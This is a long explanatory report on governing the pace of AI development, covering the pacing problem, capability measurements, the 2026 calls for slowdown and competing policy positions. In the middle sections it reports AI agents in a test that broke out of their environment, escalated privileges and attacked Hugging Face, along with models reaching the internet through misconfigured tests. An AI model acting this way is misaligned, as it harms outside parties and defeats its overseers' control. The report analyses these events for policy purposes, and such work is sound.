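# Governing the pace of AI development: the main positions, how their measures work, and the evidence from other technologies

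## What pacing AI means and why it became an issue

In the debate over artificial intelligence (AI), pacing means managing how fast AI becomes more capable relative to how fast laws, institutions and safety research adjust to it. People use the word for two different projects. One is to speed up the law in response to the pacing problem, the tendency of law and institutions to change more slowly than the technology they govern. The other is deliberate pacing, which means intentionally slowing the advance of AI capabilities, or at least keeping it from accelerating, without necessarily stopping it. A person can favour one without the other. For example, a legislator who wants an agency that can rewrite its AI rules every six months is working on the pacing problem, but may not want to delay any AI model.

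The pacing problem, in which technology changes faster than the law, is older than today's AI. Gary Marchant, Braden Allenby and Joseph Herkert popularized the phrase in 2011 with *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*, a collection of essays they edited. Laws change slowly because legislators need a majority, agencies have to consult before they make rules, and judges rule only on disputes that have already happened. A software company can release a new version without going through any comparable process.

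Even a very quick legislature would face a problem that David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life it is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its effects to decide what to change. By the time the effects are clear, people have built industries and habits around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was a British royal commission that, early in the twentieth century, judged the motor car's worst problem to be dust from untarred roads.

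The Collingridge dilemma supports both sides of the AI debate. It is a reason to act before the economy depends on the technology, but also a warning that rules written too early may address the wrong problems. Deliberate pacing is partly an attempt to get around the dilemma by extending the period in which the technology is still easy to steer. That only helps if people learn something in the meantime. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, argues that people would have learned little from extra time in 2023 because models then were too weak to show the behaviour that worries researchers. He thinks current models are capable enough to make the extra time worthwhile.

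### What there is to slow down

"Slowing AI" can mean slowing any of at least four activities. The first is training, in which a company produces a model by running enormous amounts of data through thousands of chips and adjusting the model's internal numbers until it performs well. The second is internal use, when the company's staff use the model for code and experiments. The third is public release, which gives customers access. The fourth is diffusion, the spread of the technology through the economy as hospitals, banks and schools work out how to use it.

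A rule about one of these can leave the others unaffected, or even speed them up. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, calls the term "pacing" vague and proposes a version in which companies would move resources away from the riskiest automated research and towards diffusion. This would slow progress inside the companies and speed up adoption outside them. A rule that covered only public release would miss models used inside companies. Anthropic finished training three models between July and October 2026 that it had not released, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, and its staff were already working with unreleased models.

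Compute, the processing power that chips supply, is the main physical input to training and using AI models. Engineers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP) or by how many chips run for how many hours. The same chips can train a new model, serve customers or run research experiments, so a company that does more of one has less compute for the others.

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to do the research and engineering that produces better AI systems. IFP divides the skills it requires into software engineering (writing the code for experiments and training runs) and research taste (judging which experiments are worth running). Researchers use the term recursive self-improvement for the loop in which a model helps build a more capable successor, which then helps build the next one. Recursive self-improvement is full when no human takes part in the loop.

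OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, says that fully autonomous self-improvement is not happening today, Business Standard reports, though its agents can finish some research tasks that would take a skilled person several days. According to IFP, leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated that AI research will be fully automated by 2028. The effect of full automation is much less certain. Useful data could run short, or skill at problems with checkable answers might not carry over to messier work. In either case, full automation might only keep progress at its present rate.

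### How fast AI is improving

The best-known measure of AI progress is the time horizon used by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR gives models a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long each would take a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the time horizon of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, at three and a half minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) put that of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more.

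The horizon's doubling time depends on the period measured. It was about seven months over 2019 to 2025, the figure IFP still uses, but 89 days for the period since 2024, according to METR's January table. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, estimated 4.2 months in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), using METR's stricter horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. Four months is a fair working figure, with wide error on both sides. METR also calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and by November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were warning in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities that matter for AI research had become harder to measure.

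Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) and earlier tables, Epoch scores GPT-4 at 125.8, GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150 and GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) at 167. Since September 2024 the best score has risen by about 14 points a year. The index is less affected by the quirks of any one test, but nobody can say what a gain of ten points lets a model do in an office.

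Evidence conflicts on whether AI progress sped up in 2026. IFP notes that Epoch's own testing showed no recent acceleration as of August. The strongest evidence of acceleration is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on eleven weeks of examining internal data and interviewing employees. Anthropic's scores on its version of the Capabilities Index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

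That estimate is fragile. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists METR's own caveats, including that the index favours tasks that are easy to check and that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make almost any later growth look fast. The estimate also depends heavily on unreleased models. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, finds the acceleration real and alarming, but grants that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos and otherwise no change of pace.

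Outsiders cannot settle the matter because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. He defended the redactions by saying that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap for going faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

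Much of the remaining disagreement comes from measuring different kinds of work. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot, randomly assigned people to an older or a newer Claude model and gave them eight hours to make a training script run faster. Those with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. But this was one task with a single number to reduce, and finishing such a task sooner does not speed up a whole company by the same factor. For the same reason, METR gave very little weight to informal polls in which Anthropic's employees rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI.

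Evidence from ordinary work suggests that the models are less capable. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam compares forecasts with internal data from OpenAI and Google and finds that AI completes far shorter tasks there than METR's chart would suggest. He writes that the length of tasks AI could complete at OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations had predicted. He uses little data from Anthropic because it has not published anything as detailed, so his case and METR's largely concern different firms. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Epoch's Hong (2026) tested six models on the organisation's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two at the top of its index.

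The most likely reading is that AI has sped up well-specified research at one leading company, perhaps by a factor of two, but that nobody has yet shown a similar speedup for research as a whole. The pacing problem would exist even without that broader speedup, because steady exponential growth is enough for AI to advance faster than legislatures can respond.

### A two-year law and a four-month doubling time

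Even if legislators moved quickly, a law they started drafting today might not take effect for two years. If the time horizon doubles every four months, it will double six times in those two years, a 64-fold increase. A law written for models with a 16-hour horizon would then take effect when models had a horizon of 1,024 hours, about half a year of full-time work. If the horizon doubled every seven months, it would grow about 11-fold, and if it doubled every 89 days, nearly 300-fold.

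This calculation extends a trend that may change, and it covers only the length of tasks in a test. If the horizon does become 64 times as long, a law that names particular abilities or sets a fixed threshold will probably end up describing models that no longer matter much, though the danger will not necessarily be 64 times as great.

The European Union's AI Act took much longer than two years. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its duties for general-purpose models, the kind that underlie chatbots, began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The process from proposal to enforcement took a little over 63 months, which is about nine doublings, or a factor of roughly 500, even at the slower seven-month rate. The subject of the law also changed during that time. The Commission's original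 text had no separate rules for general-purpose models, and lawmakers added them during negotiations that were still under way when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

Company rules can also lag. Anthropic has an internal early-warning threshold for the risks of automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

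### How the question came to a head in 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data online. OpenAI had given the agents a test of hacking skill called ExploitGym and reduced their usual tendency to refuse such work. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, citing OpenAI's account, reports that the agents exploited a previously unknown flaw in a piece of network software and gained higher privileges until they reached a machine with internet access. They then targeted Hugging Face as a likely place to find solutions to the test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) counted about 1,200 agents exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files, and found that about 700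 agents joined the attack. Its investigators thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked.

The damage was small, and OpenAI had deliberately removed safeguards that its public products have. The incident still mattered for pacing because it happened in internal testing, before any release, and the agents attacked a target that nobody had given them.

In the same month, employees of the leading AI companies published a short open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). By mid-September it had 1,386 signatories, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. They wrote that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They also wrote that competition keeps each company and country from slowing down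 alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier", but did not ask for a slowdown.

The signatories' comments show how much that wording leaves open. Leo Gao of OpenAI wants companies and countries to coordinate to slow the race. Ilya Sutskever, who heads the company Safe Superintelligence, thinks pacing works only internationally and that doing it badly could make things worse. The Decoder reports that Joshua Achiam of OpenAI does not know what form the tools should take and hopes they will not sprawl, and that Danny Sawyer of Google suspects deliberate pacing could do more harm than good but signed because he thinks having a plan is better than panicking. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wants the companies themselves to start designing the mechanisms. IFP adds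 that the letter does not specifically justify its claims, and finds the claim about automation better supported than those about risk and remedy.

Amodei went further on 12 September, in an essay calling for an actual slowdown. He argued that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mostly because AI was helping to build AI, and that a more capable swarm like the one in July could do catastrophic damage. He thought that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet, but he offered no calculation to support this. His plan had three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, coordination among companies in democracies, and then coordination with authoritarian states.

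Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier AI development. Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's chairman, Demis Hassabis, also backed the essay. President Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, disagreed with the call to slow down. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepted that the race was dangerous but asked why the industry should police itself. Karpf noted that the man proposing to slow the race was winning it and preparing to take his company public.

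On 30 November both companies published more detail. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined legislation that included speed limits on AI research, such as a waiting period before a new model helps to build its successor. He again rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". OpenAI argued in *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, becomes relative to people. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) explains that OpenAI would let those limits rise over time and would require developers to show adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. Both companies had by then held back some of their own work.

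The argument continued after both statements. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, replied that laws are better than blog posts and pointed to the bill he and Senator Bernie Sanders have drafted to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). A day after calling for limits, Altman said at an Amazon conference that progress had accelerated sharply in 2026 and that he expected it to do so again in 2027, according to Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026).

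### Five positions

People who would leave the pace alone expect more good than harm from faster AI, and would rather strengthen society's defences than hold the technology back. Those who would prepare for a slowdown want governments to set up monitoring, verification and other necessary tools now, and to decide later whether to use them. Advocates of speed limits want to limit the rate of AI research directly, for example with waiting periods or caps on research compute. Supporters of evidence gates would forbid the next step in training, internal use or release until the developer has produced accepted evidence of safety, but would set no fixed speed. Those who would halt the development of superintelligence argue that nobody knows how to keep control of a system far more capable than people, and that nobody should build one until that changes, if ever.

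## The case for leaving the pace alone and strengthening society

Some opponents of a slowdown think the danger is imaginary. Others take it seriously but think slowing AI down is a bad way to reduce it. President Trump expressed the first view on 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei called for a slowdown. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, he described the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world as a "hoax". He also asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy".

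The Trump administration's objections predate Amodei's essay. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation might kill the industry just as it was taking off, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. The administration's actions have been less consistent. A newsletter commentary, *AI's TACO Trade*, argues that Trump's moves against Claude Fable, an Anthropic model, made a broader pause seem more plausible, which is awkward for a president whose economic credibility depends on AI growth.

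Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, have developed the case in most detail. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society but which people learned to live with, in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They reject the idea that AI is a separate, potentially superintelligent species. They oppose only some regulation. According to Jotwell, a journal of legal reviews, they object to aggressive safety laws, such as the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, but their argument does not extend to laws on deepfakes and other present harms.

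### Failed forecasts and slow adoption

Critics of Amodei often cite GPT-2, an early language model. In 2019, when he was OpenAI's research director, the company withheld the full version for fear that it would be used for fake news, impersonation and spam. James Czerniawski of the Consumer Choice Center, an advocacy group, writes in The Blaze (2026) that GPT-2 now looks primitive and that researchers kept building without disaster. He thinks people should demand evidence for new predictions because earlier ones failed. Mises Wire, a libertarian outlet, gives a more cynical account, in which companies advertise their models by calling them dangerous and then invite the government to intervene in the market in their favour.

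GPT-2 is a fair example of a company overestimating a model's danger, but it is only one example, and we can learn little from it about systems that can break into another company's computers. Even a long run of false alarms would be weak evidence against a rare catastrophe, because a disaster with a one-in-fifty chance of happening each year will not happen in most years.

Czerniawski accepts that the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents at Anthropic demand serious investigation, but he regards them as engineering failures. Anthropic's misconfigured test environments let models reach the internet, and the company later found reckless behaviour in the models themselves. He proposes better isolation, tighter access, closer monitoring and training models to respect boundaries, all of which developers could do while capabilities advance. The first three are routine security work, but training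 a model to respect limits it can get around is an unsolved research problem, and Amodei wants extra time largely to work on it.

The argument from slow adoption has better evidence. A new capability changes little until companies have built products around it, reorganised their work and satisfied regulators. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan says he expects this to take decades. His interviewer, Yascha Mounk, recalls someone in Silicon Valley promising in 2017 that robots would be building skyscrapers within eighteen months. Economic data so far fit Narayanan's view. Even Derek Thompson, a journalist who disagrees with him about safety, accepts that GDP growth has been average, that unemployment is below 5%, and that employment and wages are rising in jobs that seemed easy to automate.

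But slow adoption mainly protects workers. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that an attacker does not have to wait for a slow organisation to adopt anything. Slow adoption offers even less protection against accidents inside AI companies. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, before any customer was involved. A company that uses its own models for research can also adopt them immediately.

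### The danger of a regulator that can stop AI

Narayanan and Kapoor also worry about what governments would do with the power to hold AI back. They call a measure extraordinary to the extent that it restricts people before any harm has occurred, burdens companies because criminals might misuse their tools, and bypasses normal lawmaking through emergency declarations or executive orders. Keeping a dangerous capability from spreading would require more and more of these measures. Governments would have to license models, restrict open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) and perhaps control what researchers publish.

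Supporters of this position point to the American campaign against encryption. The federal government imposed export controls on encryption software, proposed guaranteeing itself a way to read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released his code. Courts and later executive action undid most of this, and encryption now protects online banking. As a recent warning, Narayanan and Kapoor cite the government's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. If a government that has already used its powers against one AI company could also stop training runs, it might use that power against companies it dislikes.

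Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that the controls would have to keep expanding. The cost of training the best model keeps rising, but the cost of matching any given level of performance falls quickly. A task that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip only a couple of years later. Toner compares this to a world where the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors would start with enrichment plants and end up scrutinising anyone with a large enough plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

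This is a strong argument against trying to keep everyone from ever getting AI with a fixed capability, such as helping a novice make smallpox. It does not apply to rules about whichever models are most advanced at the time, such as a speed limit on Anthropic and OpenAI. Training those models may take hundreds of thousands of leading chips, and a regulator could monitor the few companies that own so many without inspecting anyone's laptop. Toner says her argument does not cover the frontier, or the risk that AI systems themselves take control.

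Concentration of power might be a reason to leave the pace alone. The newsletter post *taxi driver* reports the view of a critic, Baker, that Anthropic considers AI "too dangerous to distribute" while he considers it "too dangerous to centralize". The post calls this too black and white, since the United States treats firearms as both. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher quoted by Willison (2026), has suggested that if companies really want to slow self-improvement, whichever has the best model should stop using it for frontier research and let everyone else have access. Howard, who does not want a slowdown, made the suggestion to argue that the leading companies prefer versions that keep them in the lead.

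### The regulatory capture argument

Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, describe regulatory capture as an industry co-opting regulation so that it serves private rather than public welfare. Applied to pacing, the argument goes as follows:

1. Companies have a large stake in each rule and can afford lobbyists, while each member of the public has only a small stake. Companies therefore have the most influence over the rules.
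2. Safety rules impose fixed costs, such as audits, that a large company can absorb and a new one cannot.
3. The government will need experts to apply the rules, and many of them will come from organisations with ties to the large companies.
4. The rules will therefore protect the companies that are already ahead, whatever their sponsors intended.

The claim about unequal stakes comes from the economist George Stigler. Fair Observer's *The Economist Has Mistaken Incumbents for Markets* summarises his theory, which does not require anyone to be corrupt. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), a partisan but unusually specific column, gives the example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, an American regulator that never approved a new trunk airline in 40 years.

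Fixed costs favour large companies. If an audit cost $20 million a year, it would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company earning $20 billion and 20% of the revenue of one earning $100 million. Legislators can reduce the problem by exempting small companies or asking less of them. WLRN reports that the Frontier Act, a House bill from July 2026, would base its audit requirements on a company's revenue and resources. That would help a startup, but not a large challenger such as Meta. According to Townhall, Meta has the most to lose, because its open models compete with products that Anthropic and OpenAI sell.

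The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* objects that METR gets some of its money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president. METR says it takes no money from AI companies. It has also published conclusions unwelcome to Anthropic, including that the company's models may have crossed its own early-warning threshold. That is some evidence of independence, but it would still be a mistake for a regulator to rely on a single evaluator. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that bank examiners matter because the government can punish a bank, while evaluators invited in by a company have no such power behind them.

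The conclusion does not follow for every kind of safety rule. Rules that let officials decide who may compete deserve more suspicion than rules about how competitors must behave. Congress ended the Civil Aeronautics Board's control of routes and fares after 1978, and new airlines entered the market even though the Federal Aviation Administration still certified every carrier and aircraft. Kahn (2026) writes in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation.

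The economist Alex Tabarrok replied in September that the standard model of regulatory capture does not fit this case. Cowen (2026) agrees in *The correct model of AI CEO behavior*. He argues that Amodei, Altman and Musk each sincerely believe the others cannot be trusted with very powerful AI. In his view, they care more about winning the race than about capturing a regulator, and they also worry about safety. He suggests watching what companies spend on compute, which was still rising amid the talk of a pause.

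Another, simpler reply is that the rules would bind the companies that asked for them. A waiting period before a new model can help build its successor would restrict Anthropic more than a startup with no such model. Trump's objection supports this reply, because if the rules would bankrupt those companies, they would be a poor way to protect them from competition.

But members of a cartel bind themselves too. An oil producer accepts a quota because its rivals do, and all of them gain from the higher price. David Sacks, who chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, made the cartel charge on 13 September, in a post that Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reproduces. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were the frontier, so they could slow down without permission and should stop pretending that they needed to form a cartel. Either company can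 slow down alone, but if they agree on how fast each may go, they risk breaking antitrust law, as competitors do when they agree to limit output. Sacks himself ended the post by urging them to agree not to build superintelligence.

Whether pacing would protect the leading AI companies depends on its design. A limit on only the most advanced models would let followers catch up, which would go against the leaders' interests, while a limit on everyone's rate of improvement would keep the leaders ahead. Carney (2026) argues in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants* that "capture" is the wrong word, since big companies created the rules and have no need to take control of them later. *Reverse Regulatory Capture* describes industries that complain of capture as a lobbying tactic to block rules they dislike. It makes more sense to ask who gains from a particular clause than to infer its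 effect from who proposed it.

### Correcting harm after it happens

Sacks thinks AI companies already face a powerful check, because a product that enabled a severe cyberattack would expose them to enormous lawsuits. He adds that customers penalize companies whose models behave unpredictably. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta likewise says that companies have strong incentives to make their systems safe, and notes that Meta delayed its Muse agent over safety concerns without demanding that rivals do the same, according to The Indian Express' *The AI safety debate*.

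Suppose an AI agent deletes a hospital's records. To win a negligence claim, the hospital must show that the developer owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused the damage. In a product liability claim, the hospital would have to show that the agent had a defect in its manufacture, design or warnings, but for some defects it would not need to prove that anyone was careless. US courts are still deciding how far product liability covers software, while a new European directive counts software as a product.

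Courts can act only after somebody has been hurt, but this system has advantages over advance approval. No official has to predict the accident, and the company, which knows most about its model, can choose the cheapest way to prevent it. Townhall argues that liability is also fairer to small companies, because it grows with the harm a product does, whereas an audit costs every company about the same. Courts can also respond to kinds of harm that no legislator had thought of.

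Insurance can make companies pay for risk earlier. An insurer charges more for riskier practices and may refuse to cover a company that does not isolate its tests or keep adequate logs. But to set a sensible price, the insurer needs a history of losses. It also needs losses to occur independently, as burst pipes in different houses usually do. One flaw in a model that a thousand hospitals use could produce a thousand claims at once.

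Incident reporting could supply some of the missing history, as reports of near misses do in aviation. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, but it defines these largely by the harm they cause, such as a death or a disruption of critical infrastructure. An attack that reveals much about a model may therefore fall outside the definition if it does little damage. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* uses the Hugging Face attack to argue that regulators should interpret the duty according to its purpose, so that similar events are reported.

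Liability works poorly when the damage exceeds what the defendant owns, and it could not be enforced after a disaster that killed most people. Steven Shavell analysed the first problem in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). For example, a company that can pay at most $100 billion might have a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage would be $10 billion a year, but the company would expect to pay only $100 million, so it would have a financial reason to spend only about one hundredth of what prevention is worth to everyone else. For comparison, David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that COVID-19 would cost the United States more than $16 trillion.

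Defenders of liability have two answers. The first is compulsory insurance backed by an industry pool. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 created such a system for American nuclear plants, which now provides roughly $16 billion for an accident and leaves anything beyond that to Congress. But these plants also need licences, so the nuclear industry is a poor model for liability without prior approval. The second answer comes from the legal scholar Gabriel Weil, who proposed in 2024 that courts award punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been catastrophes. A company would then pay for the risk while it could still afford to. Under that rule, the Hugging Face attack might have led to very large damages, but most courts now reserve punitive damages for reckless or malicious conduct, so legislators or judges would have to change the law first.

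### Adaptation buffers and defence-first development

Preparing for misuse is more promising than suing after a disaster. Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a capability's first appearance in a leading model and its wide availability. During that time, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. For cyberattacks, she suggests training the operators of critical infrastructure, building defensive tools with the best models, and planning how the economy would recover. For biological attacks, she suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, monitoring disease, stockpiling protective equipment, and developing vaccines that work against many pathogens. She offers these as sketches, since she is not an expert in either field.

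Toner would also lengthen the buffer. Companies can delay its end by keeping a new capability private for some months. Researchers can bring its start forward by forecasting the capability, for example with uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. She therefore accepts some delay but rejects the hope of indefinite control. She also warns that the buffer may be too short if progress is very fast or several threats arrive at once.

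Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, offer a way of organising this work. They begin with a capability that has already spread and ask how to reduce the damage it does. Society can avoid a harmful use, defend against it once someone attempts it, or remedy its effects. Applied to two kinds of attack, the scheme looks like this:

| | Cyberattack on a power grid | Engineered disease |
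|---|---|---|
| **Avoid** the harmful use | Criminal penalties; AI companies closing suspicious accounts | Criminal penalties; limits on who can use specialised biological models |
| **Defend** against the attempt | Patched software; control systems kept off the internet | Screening of DNA orders; control of dangerous materials |
| **Remedy** the effects | Backup power; practised repair plans | Rapid vaccine production; protective equipment |

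The layers help because an attack has to get past all of them, and because people can improve most of them without knowing anything about AI. Bernardi and colleagues also apply the scheme to losing control to AI decision-makers, where it is less convincing. Backup power works against a known kind of failure, but a system that can anticipate and disable the backups is a different problem, and Toner says she is much less confident that adaptation would help there.

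Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, argued in *My Techno-Optimism* (2023) for accelerating technologies that make defending easier than attacking, such as cleaner indoor air, vaccines and software that can be mathematically proven secure. He prefers decentralised tools because a central protector can become a threat. Defensive technologies can be hard to single out because many tools help both sides. A program that finds security flaws, for example, can be used to fix them or exploit them. In a 2025 follow-up, Buterin discussed an international ability to cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99% for a year or two, as a fallback if liability proved too weak.

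The most serious objection to relying on resilience is that governments have neglected it, as the Knight First Amendment Institute essay acknowledges. Resilience requires legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, and Narayanan and Kapoor think that decades of accumulated procedure have left the US government bad at providing these. They grant that restrictions on AI companies look easier, because the executive branch can impose them alone. But they expect them to be more onerous and less effective, and they think better ordinary policymaking would also help with later technologies. Their argument is persuasive against a permanent regime to control AI everywhere, but less so against rules for a handful of companies, which need far fewer people to act than rebuilding the defences of every hospital and power company.

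### Giving defenders a head start

In April 2026 Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave selected organisations, including makers of widely used software, access to Claude Mythos Preview. The model had strong hacking skills, and Anthropic had decided not to release it to the public. The project aimed to use the model's lead over its rivals as an adaptation buffer. Defenders would search their own code for flaws, confirm the ones the model reported, and write and distribute patches before attackers had anything comparable.

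At the launch, Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious flaws, most of them still unpatched. The count is the company's own, and finding a flaw protects nobody until users install the fix. A better measure would be the share of flaws that users had patched by the time a comparable model became widely available. Narayanan and Kapoor judge Glasswing important but insufficient. Fuzzers, which feed a program unusual inputs until something breaks, have been better than people at finding flaws for years. They are free to everyone, including attackers, but defenders gained from them because they know their own systems best. The same advantage should help defenders who have Mythos, provided they also have the staff to act on what it finds.

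The buffer leaves little time to patch software. Townhall puts open models about four months, or 120 days, behind the best closed ones. Security researchers commonly give a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it. If the maker takes all 90 days to fix a flaw found on the first day, users have 30 days to install the patch before the buffer ends. If the flaw is found after the first month, the buffer ends before the patch is due. Publishing a patch also puts users who have not updated at risk, because attackers can find the flaw by comparing the old and new versions of the program.

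Rivals can shorten the buffer further, because it ends once any company releases an equally capable model without restrictions. One company's restraint therefore gives defenders no more time than that company's lead. If the lead fell to two months, the buffer would end before the usual 90-day repair period did. More forecasting and faster patching would help, but so would an agreement among the leading companies to hold back similar models, which is already a modest form of pacing. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that testing before release can give defenders time, but they put more weight on the schools, hospitals and small government agencies that lack the capacity to defend themselves. Many of these organizations cannot keep up with the patches they receive today, and early access to a better model would mostly give them more to install.

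## The case for preparing to slow down without doing so yet

Some people who see no reason to slow AI development today still want governments to be able to slow it later. A government that knows little about what happens inside AI companies, employs few people who could interpret it and lacks suitable legal powers would have to choose in an emergency between doing nothing and shutting down far more than it needed to. Better options take years to build, so supporters of this position want governments to start building them now and decide whether to slow down when there is more evidence. The employees who signed the July open letter asked for much the same thing.

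### Radical Optionality

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, give the fullest version of the argument. They published it in April, before the Hugging Face attack, and it rests on four assumptions:

1. There is a real possibility that, within ten years, AI will change society at least as much as the industrial revolution did.
2. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what harm they might cause or how best to govern them.
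3. A technology that powerful, with military as well as civilian uses, will come under some government oversight sooner or later.
4. Governments need years to build the capacity to oversee it competently.

If all four are true, waiting to build capacity is a mistake, because it would arrive after the government needed it. Writing detailed restrictions now is also a mistake, because they would probably address the wrong problem and be hard to remove. Winter and Bullock give the example of the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which Congress passed to deal with home taping. The personal computer almost immediately made the law mostly obsolete.

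The third assumption is meant for libertarians. Someone can think that the United States overregulated nuclear power and still not want private individuals to buy nuclear weapons. If AI becomes as important to the military as nuclear weapons, the government will regulate it, and Winter and Bullock expect an unprepared government to do so more harshly and less competently than a prepared one.

Supporters of this position want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now but to put almost unlimited money, effort and political capital into preparing for it. Even if a measure had a 95% chance of being useless, they argue, the 5% chance that it helps would justify the effort many times over. This argument is too broad, because it would justify almost anything with a small chance of helping. Political capital and AI experts are also scarce, even when money is not. But none of the measures they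 propose needs an unlimited budget, so a more modest version of the argument is enough to support them.

Winter and Bullock also argue that AI can be made safer without slowing progress. They cite a rule the Commerce Department proposed under President Biden that would have required developers of the most advanced models to report their safety test results and security measures. They estimate that about five companies would each have needed to send one email every few months. None of those companies objected to the basic idea, but the government abandoned the rule after Trump revoked the executive order behind it.

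Their other proposals include independent audits, government testing of models, whistleblower protection, and better security for model weights, the internal numbers a thief would need to copy a model. They would also let agencies define which models a law covers, because agencies can update a definition faster than legislators. California's SB 1047, the safety bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model from a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million.

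Winter and Bullock are right that most of this preparation would barely slow anyone down, although audits are more of a burden than emails. Their claim covers only the preparation. If a government orders a company to stop training a model, it slows that company down and again has to trade speed for safety.

### The Institute for Progress plan

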